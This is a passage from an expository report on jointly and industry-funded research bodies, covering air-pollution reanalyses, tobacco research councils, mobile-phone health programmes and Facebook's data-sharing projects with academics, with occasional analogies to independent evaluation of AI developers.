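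Sulphur dioxide, a gas that also comes from burning fuel, can form sulphate particles in the air. It might have caused some of the deaths itself, or it might have been a better marker of local pollution than the particle figures were. Sulphur dioxide and fine particles tend to rise and fall together, so their effects are hard to separate. The estimates also depended on the model. When the team allowed for unmeasured differences between cities, the relative risk for fine particles was 1.14, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.32, even after adjusting for sulphur dioxide.

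The team concluded that more than one component of city air might be responsible, and the institute's reviewers agreed. Regulating fine particles alone might therefore address only part of the problem.

Another unexpected result was that the link between particles and death was strongest among people who had not finished high school and weak or absent among those with more education. The reviewers suggested that poorer health, diet or medical care might make less educated people more vulnerable, but nobody could test this properly. The original authors concluded that the study might have understated the risk to the country as a whole, because the American Cancer Society's volunteers had recruited unusually well-educated people.

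The institute published its reviewers' criticisms alongside the results. The reviewers wrote that six data points could not justify the kind of statistical analysis in the Six Cities study, which should simply have listed the death rates with the other facts about each city. They also found that Krewski's adjustments for geography might have removed some of the real effect of pollutants that spread over whole regions.

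In their reply, Dockery, Pope and their co-authors complained that the reanalysis seemed at times "an attempt to bludgeon the data until they succumbed". They argued that anyone who tries enough models will eventually get a false result by chance. They still called the work a substantial contribution and were impressed by how well their findings had held up. But the reanalysis had cost $899,046, and they thought such work should be reserved for rare cases with a great deal at stake.

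### A software error in the institute's own study

The National Morbidity, Mortality, and Air Pollution Study tested whether more people die just after a day of bad air. Its researchers, based mainly at Johns Hopkins University, compared daily deaths in the 90 largest US cities with levels of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across. The original report (Health Effects Institute, 2000) estimated that deaths rose by roughly 0.5 percent for every extra 10 micrograms of PM10 per cubic metre of air the day before.

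An effect that small is easy to lose among the others. Deaths also vary with the season and the weather, and so does pollution. The researchers therefore used a model that can be written in simplified form as

log(expected deaths) = β × PM10 + f(date) + g(weather)

Here f and g are smooth curves that account for the effects of season and weather, and β is the effect of pollution after accounting for both. The team fitted the curves with S-Plus, a standard statistics package, which adjusted each part of the model in turn until the answer had almost stopped changing.

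The default setting let the program stop too early. Dominici, McDermott and colleagues (2002), in *On the use of generalized additive models in time-series studies*, showed that this could bias the results when the effect was small and the model contained at least two such curves. Air pollution studies often had both features. Stricter settings, as Samet, Dominici and colleagues (2002), in *New Problems for an Old Design*, reported, changed the 90-city estimate as follows:

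| Method | Increase in deaths per 10 micrograms of PM10 |
|---|---|
| Original software settings | 0.41% |
| Same method, stricter settings | 0.27% |
| A different statistical method | 0.21% |

An extra 10 micrograms would therefore account for two or three of every 1,000 deaths in a city, instead of four. The evidence for an effect remained strong, since the 0.27 percent estimate was more than five times its standard error, but the corrections had reduced the estimated effect by between a third and a half.

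Another group, which included Krewski and his colleague Richard Burnett, found that a separate fault in the same software could make results look more precise than they were. Samet and colleagues explained that this did not affect estimates pooled across many cities, but it could affect single-city studies.

The researchers who conducted the national study found the faulty default themselves. They had an obvious reason to keep quiet, because the error had made their finding look more important and the EPA was about to rely on it. The institute's reviewers had missed the problem two years earlier, despite their attention to statistics. The institute's safeguards covered the researchers' choices better than they covered the tools that everyone in the field used.

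The discovery came as the EPA was finishing a major review of the evidence on particles. It delayed the review and attracted press attention, according to Dominici, McDermott and Hastie in *Improved Semi-Parametric Time Series Models of Air Pollution and Mortality*.

The institute collected the corrections in a single volume, *Revised Analyses of Time-Series Studies of Air Pollution and Health* (2003). The first part contains new analyses of the national study by the study's own researchers. The second contains 21 short reports on other studies, which the EPA had selected. Special panels of reviewers wrote a commentary on each part. The EPA therefore influenced which studies were revised, but it did not write the assessments.

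This check was weaker than the one in 2000 because the original researchers, not outsiders, reran the numbers. It was also much faster. The institute published the volume in May 2003, within a year of the error's discovery. A full investigation of the data was less necessary because the cause of the error was known.

### What credibility amounted to

The American Lung Association's president, John Kirkwood, welcomed the revised results in *Statement of John L. Kirkwood* (2003) and pointed out that government and industry both funded the institute. "Even the polluters must admit that the danger is real," he said. But the statistician Paul Switzer, criticizing an EPA assessment, cited the same report as evidence that the results depended heavily on how researchers modelled the weather. The report supported both readings, since the effect had survived the correction but its size had changed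 with the method.

The 2000 reanalysis was also disputed. In Fox News' *The EPA's Secret Science*, a critic noted that adding data on exercise reduced the estimated risk by almost 30 percent. That figure is consistent with the institute's tables, in which adding exercise lowers the excess risk in the American Cancer Society study from 18 to 13 percent. The critic also attacked the quality of the exercise data and the use of volunteers to collect it. The institute's reviewers had already described the recruitment problem.

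Arnett (2010) went further in *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter PM2.5 Standards, Lung Disease and Mortality*, claiming that the EPA's limits cost at least $70 billion a year and did not benefit health. The essay, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, gives the same relative risks as the original authors, 1.26 and 1.17. Arnett objected that these showed "only a weak association", too weak to justify the limits.

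Opponents trusted the institute's figures, including the awkward ones, enough to quote them against each other, though the institute did not persuade everyone that fine particles kill. A less candid report might have given the EPA a clearer victory in 2000, but critics would have had more reason to suspect the institute of hiding something.

Later research made the original findings more secure than a single reanalysis could. In 2009 the institute published an extended analysis of the American Cancer Society study. According to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009), the analysis confirmed the danger of particle pollution and suggested that its effect on deaths from heart disease might be much larger than scientists had thought.

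### The fight for public data

Some critics objected mainly that the public had not seen the confidential records that Krewski's team had examined. In October 1998, while the reanalysis was under way, Congress passed an amendment by Richard Shelby, a Republican senator from Alabama. It required the White House budget office to make data from federally funded research available through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records.

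The budget office interpreted the amendment narrowly. Its 1999 rule covered only data behind published findings that an agency had used in a legally binding decision, and it protected medical information whose release would invade someone's privacy. The amendment therefore established a right to some research data, but not to health records like those in the Six Cities study.

The issue returned in 2018, when EPA administrator Scott Pruitt proposed a rule called "Strengthening Transparency in Regulatory Science". It would have limited the agency's use of important studies whose data outsiders could not obtain and check. Supporters said that the public should not have to obey rules based on secret evidence. Opponents replied that the rule would also exclude good evidence, because many of the best health studies depend on confidential records.

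One supporter, James Enstrom (2018), told the EPA that a 2017 reanalysis of the same American Cancer Society group had found no robust link between fine particles and total deaths. That contradicted both Krewski's team and the institute's 2009 analysis. Sharing data with another researcher does not end a dispute if the two sides have not first agreed on who should do the work and which tests to run. The institute's reanalysis carried more weight partly because known critics had helped oversee it.

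Researchers also looked for data that would be harder to call secret. A 2017 study co-led by Francesca Dominici, who had helped find the software error, used records from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes these records as the largest and most public data on Americans' health. The team found that fine particles raised death rates even where the air met national standards.

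The EPA issued a softened version of its transparency rule in January 2021, in the last weeks of the first Trump administration. It told officials to give more weight to studies whose data others could check. The agency put the rule into effect immediately by calling it a matter of internal procedure. Later that month a federal judge in Montana, Brian Morris, found that the rule was not merely procedural, and on February 1 he struck it down at the request of the new Biden administration. Morris based his decision on how the EPA had made the rule, so the court never decided whether a regulator may rely on confidential data that independent scientists have checked.

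### The 2024 particle standard

By then the argument was about lower levels of pollution. The EPA had set its annual limit for fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre in 2012 and decided in 2020 to keep it. The institute had funded three teams to study health effects in places with relatively clean air. Greenbaum told a National Academies workshop in 2022 that their work covered 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans.

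In February 2024 the EPA lowered the limit to 9 micrograms, estimating that this could prevent up to 4,500 early deaths. The Health Effects Institute, which takes no policy positions, responded with an announcement headed "Robust scientific evidence supports EPA's new air quality standard to improve public health". The text only acknowledged the decision, but the headline came close to an endorsement, the sort of statement the board had long tried to avoid.

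Utility Dive reports that 24 Republican state attorneys general and a group of industry organizations, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, sued over the new limit in March 2024, weeks after the EPA set it. Their main arguments were legal, according to the summary in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). Industry groups said the EPA had no authority to reopen the 2020 decision early, and several states said concerns about environmental justice had tainted the process. The challengers also called the decision arbitrary, which left some room to question the EPA's use of the science.

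In November 2025, under the second Trump administration, the EPA stopped defending its own standard and asked the court to cancel it, arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority and unreasonably ignored the costs. It could make both arguments without denying that fine particles kill people. The Supreme Court had held in 2001, in a case over the 1997 limits, that the Clean Air Act does not let the EPA consider costs when it sets these standards.

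The agency kept the limit at 12 micrograms in 2020, lowered it in 2024 and tried to abandon the lower limit in 2025. New research partly explains the 2024 change, but the 2025 attempt followed a change of president. A jointly funded body can help opponents agree on how many deaths a pollutant causes, but it cannot settle how much to spend on preventing those deaths or which official has the power to decide.

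On June 26, 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected both the lawsuits and the EPA's request, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Kentucky v. EPA*. The ruling left the limit of 9 micrograms in force. The EPA still had to designate the parts of the country that exceed it, a step that triggers local plans to clean up the air. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PM2.5 NAAQS Quick Take* (2026), published in July, predicted that pressure on the agency to make those designations would grow unless it appealed.

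## Research bodies funded by industry: tobacco and mobile phones

American tobacco companies funded two research bodies that had scientific advisers and peer review, like the Health Effects Institute, but the companies used these bodies to defend cigarettes. The mobile phone industry faced a health scare in the 1990s. It funded a research programme alone in the United States and later shared the cost of a British one with the government, so the two programmes studied nearly the same question under different arrangements.

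### The Council for Tobacco Research

Cigarette makers founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer mounted, and later renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (2024) traces the committee to a public relations strategy. SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*, a page on a wiki about corporate influence, quotes the council's public claim that a scientific advisory board picked independent scientists, who then had "complete scientific freedom".

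The promise was partly true. Even the council's critics described one of its grant boards as independent. That board funded basic science and worked with the University of Minnesota, according to a 1998 report in the Minnesota Daily, the university's student newspaper.

But the council also ran "special projects", which did not go through the board. According to the findings the U.S. Department of Justice (2003) proposed to the court in its 1999 lawsuit against the cigarette companies, lawyers recommended a project, the companies approved it, and the lawyers then administered it. The department listed approvals by six manufacturers, including Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard.

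Those were one side's claims, but Judge Gladys Kessler, who heard the case for nine months, accepted most of the government's fraud allegations. Her opinion, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2006), contains more than 4,000 findings of fact. It covers the special projects under the heading "Joint Research Activity Directed by Defendants' Executives and Lawyers", in the same part as "witness development" and the lawyers' own special accounts. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2016), she found "overwhelming evidence" that the companies had run an illegal racketeering enterprise.

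Another court had already considered how the companies picked the projects. Plaintiffs suing the manufacturer Liggett sought 305 documents about the projects. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York (1997) cited its earlier conclusion that the projects served "the economic interests of the tobacco industry".

Putting lawyers in charge also helped keep the work secret, because the companies withheld documents by claiming the legal privilege that normally protects what clients and their lawyers tell each other. In December 1997 a Minnesota judge, Kenneth Fitzpatrick, released papers held by Liggett, which had broken with the other companies. He ruled that the privilege could not shelter "a conspiracy of silence and suppression of scientific research".

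These records show how the companies chose projects and hid them, but not that every special project was bad science. SourceWatch thinks some of the research was genuine. The companies could get what they needed even from honest scientists by deciding which questions to ask and which answers to release. An AI developer could do something similar by giving open grants for academic safety research while its law firm commissioned the sensitive evaluations.

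### The Center for Indoor Air Research

By the late 1980s the tobacco industry was also worried that evidence that passive smoking caused disease would strengthen the case for banning smoking in public places. Lorillard, Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds responded in 1988 by founding the Center for Indoor Air Research, whose stated mission was to fund high-quality, objective research on indoor air, including tobacco smoke.

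Internally, the industry described the purpose differently. SourceWatch's *Center for Indoor Air Research* quotes the minutes of a December 1987 executive committee meeting of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group. The new center was to move interest beyond "the misplaced emphasis solely on environmental tobacco smoke". The founders had therefore planned a form of agenda capture before the center funded its first study.

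The center's grants went to respected universities. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* (2022), a study of internal industry documents, lists two grants for research at Johns Hopkins University: $431,007 to study charcoal smoke and respiratory infections, and $806,892 to study the genetics and epidemiology of asthma. Both were reasonable subjects, but they drew attention to causes of illness other than cigarettes. The study concludes that the industry used the center to undermine research linking passive smoking to asthma. But the center also paid $389,805 for a Tulane University project on what happened to asthmatic children when their parents quit smoking.

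Like the council, the center had two ways to approve a project. Scientists judged some proposals by peer review, and tobacco executives directly approved others, which the center called "special-reviewed". *Industry-Funded Research and Conflict of Interest* (Barnes and Bero, 1996) compared the two kinds. The special-reviewed projects were more likely to concern passive smoking, to support the industry's position, and to appear in the industry's arguments against restrictions on smoking in public places.

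The same companies paid for both kinds of project, so the method of selection can explain the difference between them but the source of the money cannot. The comparison does not prove that anyone altered results, since executives could have picked researchers whose conclusions they could predict.

Barnes and Bero suspected that the peer-reviewed projects also helped the industry, by giving the center credibility and good publicity and diverting attention to other indoor pollutants. If so, sound peer review made the center more useful to its sponsors, because outsiders who checked the reviewed projects would find little wrong with them.

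### Reviews of passive smoking

Barnes and Bero then studied review articles, which summarize existing research and which officials often read instead of the original studies. Their 1998 paper, *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, covered 106 reviews. Authors with tobacco industry ties wrote 31 of them, and 29 of those concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 reached the same conclusion.

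The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 29 to 2 for authors with industry ties and 10 to 65 for the rest, which gives an odds ratio of about 94. After adjusting for article quality, topic, year and peer review status, Barnes and Bero estimated the ratio at 88.4, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5. The interval is wide because only two of the industry-linked reviews found harm, but even its lower end is a very large difference.

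People with ties to tobacco companies wrote nearly three quarters of the reviews that concluded passive smoking was not harmful. This does not show that money changed anyone's mind, because the industry may have recruited scientists who already doubted the evidence. Either way, the effect on an official trying to judge the evidence would have been much the same.

### How the tobacco bodies ended

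*Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* (2023) recounts that in 1998 the big cigarette companies settled lawsuits brought by US states, and that the settlement required the council, the center and the Tobacco Institute to be dissolved. Neither the council nor the center had reformed itself. Two years after the settlement, Philip Morris started a new programme of grants to outside researchers, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR)*.

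Kessler went further in 2006. Besides banning false statements about smoking, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* permanently barred the companies it covered from "reconstituting the form or function" of any of the three organizations. It also made manufacturers keep their internal documents on public websites, at their own expense, until 2016. An appeals court upheld her finding of liability and almost all of these remedies in 2009, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

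### Wireless Technology Research

In 1993 a Florida man drew national attention with a lawsuit claiming that a mobile phone had caused his wife's brain cancer. CTIA, the US wireless industry's trade association, discussed a research effort with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which proposed running it jointly. GAO's *Research and Regulatory Efforts on Mobile Phone Health Issues* (2001) reports that CTIA declined, mainly because it feared that government bureaucracy would slow the work.

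The association instead created its own advisory group and promised it $25 million over five years. At first it paid the group month by month. The GAO warned in 1994 that this could raise questions about objectivity, since the association could stop paying at short notice. In 1995 the group became Wireless Technology Research, a nonprofit funded by the industry but meant to be free of its control. A board of outside scientists, coordinated through Harvard University's Center for Risk Analysis, reviewed its activities.

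This separation also left the nonprofit without outside oversight. George Carlo chaired its three-person board and managed it from day to day, so he did not report to CTIA or anyone else. The FDA did not oversee it either. FDA officials told the GAO that the organization was private, rarely asked for the agency's advice and did not always follow it.

In July 1997, the Harvard reviewers wrote to Carlo to complain that Wireless Technology Research was secretive about its finances and did not always take expert advice on the direction of its research. They acknowledged that lawsuits and funding problems had disrupted the work. But they accused Carlo of appearing to give in to political and industry pressure, and of raising expectations without paying for enough original research, according to RCR Wireless News' *Harvard Peer Board Frustrated with WTR*.

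Carlo later conceded to the GAO that the programme should have been more open. He defended its small output by saying that its mission included tracking new evidence and finding ways to reduce any risk, as well as sponsoring studies. Scientists and officials who spoke to the auditors thought some of the research was useful, but questioned the choice of projects and how little the money had produced. The programme spent about $28 million. IEEE Spectrum's *Are Mobile Phones Safe?* reported that it closed in December 1999 "with no official pronouncement and only a handful of published studies".

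By then Carlo had fallen out with the industry too. In May 1999 he announced that two unpublished studies raised concerns about cancer. One had found genetic damage in human blood cells exposed to phone signals. The other, he said, had found a statistically significant risk of a rare type of tumour. But the analysis of the second study was unfinished, and its lead researcher disagreed with Carlo's reading. The published study, which appeared in 2000, showed no association between phone use and brain tumours.

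Carlo told the GAO that he had spoken early because the possible threat to the public was so serious. CTIA's president, Thomas Wheeler, replied in a letter quoted by the Multinational Monitor that Carlo had told the association's board the results posed no public health threat. Wheeler also wrote that CTIA had never received studies definitively showing harm. There was no second sponsor or overseer, so nobody trusted by both sides could say what the findings meant.

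The industry then accepted the FDA's help under an agreement signed in June 2000. The FDA decided what kinds of studies were needed, ranked the proposals and reviewed the results, while CTIA paid for everything. Formally, this gave the industry more power than before, since CTIA made the final decision on which proposals to fund. But CTIA put the FDA's first recommendations into its request for proposals unchanged. The GAO pointed out that if the FDA did not publish its advice on individual proposals, outsiders could not tell whether CTIA was following it.

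### The British programme

In 2000 a British expert group under Sir William Stewart recommended a large research programme, with phone companies and the public sector sharing the cost and a "demonstrably independent panel" in charge. The government and the industry agreed, and the Mobile Telecommunications and Health Research Programme (MTHR) began in 2001 with £7.36 million, half from each.

MTHR eventually received about £13.6 million. According to its *Mobile Telecommunications and Health Research Programme Report 2012* (2013), about £12 million of this was core funding, provided in roughly equal shares. Government departments and companies added the rest for research outside the core priorities. A committee of independent experts, most of them senior academics, set those priorities, chose the projects and supervised them. Unlike the Harvard reviewers, the committee made the decisions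 itself.

| | Wireless Technology Research | British programme |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1993–1999, including its predecessor | 2001–2012 |
| Spending or funding | About $28 million | About £13.6 million |
| Sponsors | Industry | Government and industry |
| Who chose the studies | Its own management, with outside advice | Independent committee |
| Output | A handful of published studies | 31 projects, almost 60 journal papers |

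The British budget was no bigger than the American one at the exchange rates of those years. But the British programme ran for longer, and lawsuits did not disrupt it on the scale the Harvard reviewers described, so joint funding may explain only part of the difference in output.

The committee also put each completed project's final report on the programme's website, so a disappointing result could not go unpublished. Most of the results were reassuring. One team compared almost 1,400 young children who had cancer with four times as many who did not, and found no link between the cancers and the mothers' exposure to phone masts during pregnancy. Another found no association between phone use and leukaemia, although people who had used phones for more than 15 years showed a possible increase in risk for one form of the disease that was not statistically significant.

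Reassuring results invite suspicion when phone companies paid for half of the programme, and the interests of the government, which also sponsored it, were not wholly opposed to theirs. The government's emergency services used a radio system called TETRA, which had worried the public and which the programme also tested. Three double-blind studies found no specific harm from TETRA signals. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew when the signal was on, which makes it harder for anyone's hopes to affect the result.

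The committee left open whether phones were safe in the long run, because some cancers take many years to appear. It helped to set up COSMOS, a study that follows a large number of users over time. The chairman, David Coggon, stressed this caution when the final report came out, and the Science Media Centre included it in its summary. When the programme closed in 2012, the Department of Health took over COSMOS and any new research. This removed the independent committee, although the department still manages such work on behalf of the original funders, according to MTHR.

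### Does the source of funding predict the result?

The British and American programmes are only two cases. In *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects*, Huss, Egger and colleagues (2006) looked for a wider pattern in 59 experiments, published between 1995 and 2005, that exposed people to the kind of radiation phones emit and measured effects such as changes in brain activity, reaction times and hormone levels. They sorted the experiments by funding source and counted how many reported at least one statistically significant effect.

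| Funding | Studies | Reported an effect | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Double-blind | Adequate statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry only | 12 | 33% | 0.11 (0.02–0.78) | 8% | 25% |
| Public or charity | 11 | 82% | 1 (reference) | 27% | 27% |
| Mixed | 14 | 71% | 0.56 (0.08–3.80) | 57% | 50% |
| Not reported | 22 | 77% | 0.76 (0.12–4.70) | 14% | 5% |

Four of the 12 industry-funded studies found an effect and eight did not, so the odds of finding one were 0.5. Nine of the 11 studies funded by public bodies or charities found an effect and two did not, so the odds were 4.5. Dividing 0.5 by 4.5 gives the odds ratio of 0.11. Adjusting for study quality, design and other factors, one at a time, barely changed the result.

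The industry's studies also measured more outcomes, with a median of 17.5 each against 10 in the public or charity group, so they should have produced more positive findings by chance alone. At the usual threshold for significance, a harmless signal will still appear to have an effect in one test out of 20. A study with 17 or 18 independent tests would therefore report at least one false effect almost 60 percent of the time, and one with 10 tests about 40 percent of the time. The industry's studies reported fewer effects than chance would suggest, and the public ones reported more. This is only a rough check, because the tests within a study are not independent and the groups are small, but it suggests that selective reporting could have affected both groups.

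Huss and colleagues could not say which kind of funding gave the most accurate answer. They said public agencies and charities might be more likely to fund researchers with an environmentalist agenda, who might overestimate the effects. They also left out a study funded by a company that sold shields against phone radiation and so had an obvious interest in finding a danger.

Funders may also have asked different questions. None of the industry studies tested memory or other thinking skills, but more than half of the mixed-funded ones did. Five of the 12 industry studies measured hormones, but no public or mixed-funded study did. Most of the public experiments placed the antenna next to the ear, as in a real call, while most of the industry experiments did not or were unclear about it. If phone signals affect one part of the body but not another, two honest groups of researchers could get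 opposite results by measuring different things. Adjusting for one factor at a time in 59 small studies cannot rule this out.

The mixed-funded studies had the best methods, including blinding in over half of them, which is encouraging for joint funding. Their results were closer to those of the public studies than to those of the industry studies. But the confidence interval for their odds ratio runs from 0.08 to 3.80, so it is compatible with a bias as strong as the industry's or with none. "Mixed" means only that some money came from industry and some from elsewhere, so the sponsors may not have agreed on a board or given up control of the work.

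Readers at the time could rarely have made even this rough comparison. More than a third of the articles did not report who had paid for the research. None of the 31 journals printed a statement about authors' conflicts of interest, although 15 had policies on the subject by 2005.

### What the captured bodies lacked

The tobacco bodies had competent scientists, but these scientists could rule only on the proposals that the companies chose to send them. Nobody could stop an executive or a lawyer from approving a study without their review. Requiring every project to go through the same independent committee would have prevented this, as long as the companies could not dismiss the committee.

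Neither body had a sponsor that wanted cigarettes regulated, such as a health agency with reason to ask what the special projects were for. The companies therefore kept their secrets until courts and state governments forced them to release the documents.

Wireless Technology Research is a less clear case of capture, since its chairman ended up fighting the industry that paid him. Its reviewing board could see what was going wrong but had no power to do more than write a letter. The organization was also not required to publish finished results before its chairman interpreted them for the public.

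## Outside research on Facebook: scholars who depended on the company's data

*Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research* points out that social media companies have exclusive access to their data, which gives them influence over which studies scholars can do at all. Air pollution researchers, by contrast, can put up their own monitors, and smoking researchers can recruit their own smokers. Evaluators of AI models are in a similar position to social media scholars, since the evaluators' work depends on the goodwill of a few developers, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, has opened its data to outside scholars in two large projects. In both, the scholars could publish without the company's approval of their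 findings, but the company's control of the data caused problems.

### Dividing access from publication

Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, founded Social Science One in 2018. They began work on it days after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic had sold Facebook users' data to a political consultancy. *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily 2019) describes a standoff in which outside academics could publish freely but could not get companies' data, while consultants and employees could see a company's data but needed its permission to publish.

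They proposed splitting the work between two groups. Senior academics on a commission would sign confidentiality agreements, see whatever they needed inside the company, and give up the right to publish from it. They would work out which questions researchers could answer with the data and invite proposals. A second group of independent scholars would receive data for approved projects and publish without needing Facebook's approval. The commission would vouch for the data and would have a duty to tell the public if Facebook broke the agreement.

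Eight foundations, including the Hewlett Foundation and the Charles Koch Foundation, funded the research, and Facebook paid for none of it. The foundations pooled their money, so no grant came from a single foundation. The Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit that supports academic research, handled the grants and helped run peer review. Neither Facebook nor the foundations had a vote on who received data or money.

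Facebook and the foundations appointed the two co-chairs together, much as the EPA and the vehicle makers agree on the board of the Health Effects Institute. But Facebook needed nothing from the foundations as badly as the scholars needed its data. Facebook also chose the general topic and could stop a project that threatened users' privacy or its own legal position or competitive standing.

The agreed topic was social media and democracy, and Facebook described the focus as "entirely prospective", on upcoming elections. Yet alarm about foreign influence in the 2016 US election and the Brexit referendum had prompted the partnership. King and Persily argued in defence that few companies would help with research designed solely to judge their own actions. They were probably right, but this focus meant accepting some agenda capture from the start.

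### Waiting for the data

The first dataset was supposed to show what kinds of people saw, clicked and shared links on Facebook. King and Persily expected to spend about two months preparing it. In January 2019, half a year after Facebook committed to sharing the data, Social Science One announced a delay. According to Poynter (2019), the organization cited the European Union's new privacy law and Facebook's settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, which restricted how the company handled personal data.

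The first grants went ahead that spring. Social Science Space's *SSRC, Social Science One Name Social Media Research Grantees* (2019) reports that peer reviewers had chosen the projects without Facebook's input. But many of the teams then had nothing to analyse. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Said It Would Give Detailed Data To Academics. They’re Still Waiting* quotes an unnamed person close to the talks who believed Facebook was worried about what researchers might find. Joshua Tucker of New York University, whose own team was waiting, did not think the company was stalling on purpose. Facebook had close to 20 employees on the project and said the work was harder than it had expected.

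On August 27, 2019, the foundations gave Facebook until September 30 to deliver the remaining data, and wanted to wind the project down if it did not. *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (Nelson, 2019) relayed their complaint that 83 approved scholars had only part of the promised data and that some could not complete their research without the rest.

In mid-September, Facebook released a dataset that covered about 32 million links but was far less detailed than the scholars had expected. One funder, Arnold, complained that it "was not adequate to answer most questions researchers had proposed", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Facebook Gives Researchers Too Little Data to Complete Project, Donor Says*. On October 1, the Hewlett Foundation announced that it and its partners would not extend their support.

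The foundations' threat to withdraw their money put little pressure on Facebook because the money went to the scholars, for whom losing it would have been serious. By then the foundations had provided up to $600,000 for 12 projects, according to *Nature* figures relayed by the *Eastern Mirror*.

The commission could also use publicity to put pressure on the company. In December, Social Science One's *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee* described the situation as "untenable". It also called for public authorities to help set up independent audits of platform data, because even careful scholars had to trust that the company's data was complete and accurate.

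Facebook released the full dataset, which contained more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million links, on February 13, 2020. The release had taken 20 months. King and Persily wrote in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they had spent most of that time negotiating over privacy. They thought Facebook read the law too strictly, but they conceded that Facebook, unlike them, had just had to pay a $5 billion fine after Cambridge Analytica.

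The compromise was differential privacy, a set of techniques that add random noise to figures and censor some of them, so that nobody can work out what any one person did. Noise also distorts research. In the simplest case, where a scholar uses one noisy figure to predict something else, the estimated effect shrinks on average to

true effect × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the true figures and N is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, the scholar will find about half of the real effect. King and his colleagues developed statistical methods to correct for this, and Facebook agreed to use them. The corrected results were still less certain than results from the original data, and questions about small groups became hard or impossible to answer.

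Facebook did keep its central promise. King and Persily reported that the company played no part in approving researchers and did not ask to approve any findings.

### Half of the American users

In August 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the dataset did not match figures Facebook had published about its most popular posts. He was one of the European advisers who had called for independent audits in 2019. On September 10 Facebook admitted that it had left out every US user with no detectable political leaning, about half of its US users. Data from other countries was unaffected.

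At least 110 researchers had received the flawed data since February 2020, and dozens of papers relied on it, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. Persily, who had by then left Social Science One, called the error "a fundamental breach of promises". Researchers said they had lost months of work, and one apparently feared deliberate sabotage (Smith, 2021, *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*). Facebook apologized and began to correct the data.

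The missing half of users never engaged with political pages. They probably read different news from people who did, so any estimate for the whole country was suspect. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner had to add a notice to *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* saying that it described only the half whom Facebook had included.

Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in *Addendum to: Research note*, measured how much the error in Facebook's data had affected one of their own studies. In the original data, 10 percent of clicks on links in December 2018 went to fake news, compared with 7 percent in the corrected data. In a separate, representative sample, the share was only 2.5 percent. The Facebook figure was higher because the dataset left out links with fewer than 100 public shares, and people are more likely to share fake news publicly.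 The study's main conclusion did not change. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which is evidence against sabotage.

Still, the flaw went unnoticed for a year and a half, even though senior academics were supposed to vouch for the data. An audit of the dataset against Facebook's user records, like the one in the Six Cities reanalysis, might have caught the error before the first paper came out.

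### The 2020 election study

The second project began in the spring of 2020, a few months after the release of the full dataset. This time outside academics, led by Tucker and Talia Stroud, worked directly with the company's researchers to study how Facebook and Instagram affected the US presidential election. They planned 17 papers. Most of what outsiders know about the terms of the collaboration comes from Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who observed the project throughout. He described them in an interview, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023).

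| Matter | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Costs | Meta paid for the study, but the outside academics took no money from it |
| Kinds of experiment | Meta ruled out new features that it would have had to build |
| Research design and methods | Outside academics |
| Individual users' data | Meta's researchers only |
| Order of the papers | Both sides, with Meta guiding the discussion |
| Interpretation and wording | Outside academics, unless Meta raised a privacy or legal objection |

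The academics could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen, but they could not load the raw data onto their own machines. They could have gotten the data by becoming temporary employees, as other scholars have done, but they refused because they expected intense scrutiny and wanted no financial tie to the company.

They also preregistered the studies, filing their hypotheses and methods before seeing the results. One hypothesis, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, was that people would become less polarized if they saw posts in chronological order instead of the order Facebook's algorithm chose. Another rule kept the results from Meta employees outside the research team until shortly before publication.

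The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed. Removing posts that other users had reshared did not reduce polarization either, and left people knowing less about politics. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) found that posts from sources that share a user's politics were common but did not make users more polarized.

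Papers from the project were still coming out three years later. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes an experiment that cut people's exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70 percent, again without changing their attitudes. These experiments are good but narrow. They lasted a few months, so they cannot show how years of using Facebook affect a person or a country. They also took place at the height of a bitter campaign, which Wagner thought was probably the hardest time to reduce polarization.

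### "Independence by permission"

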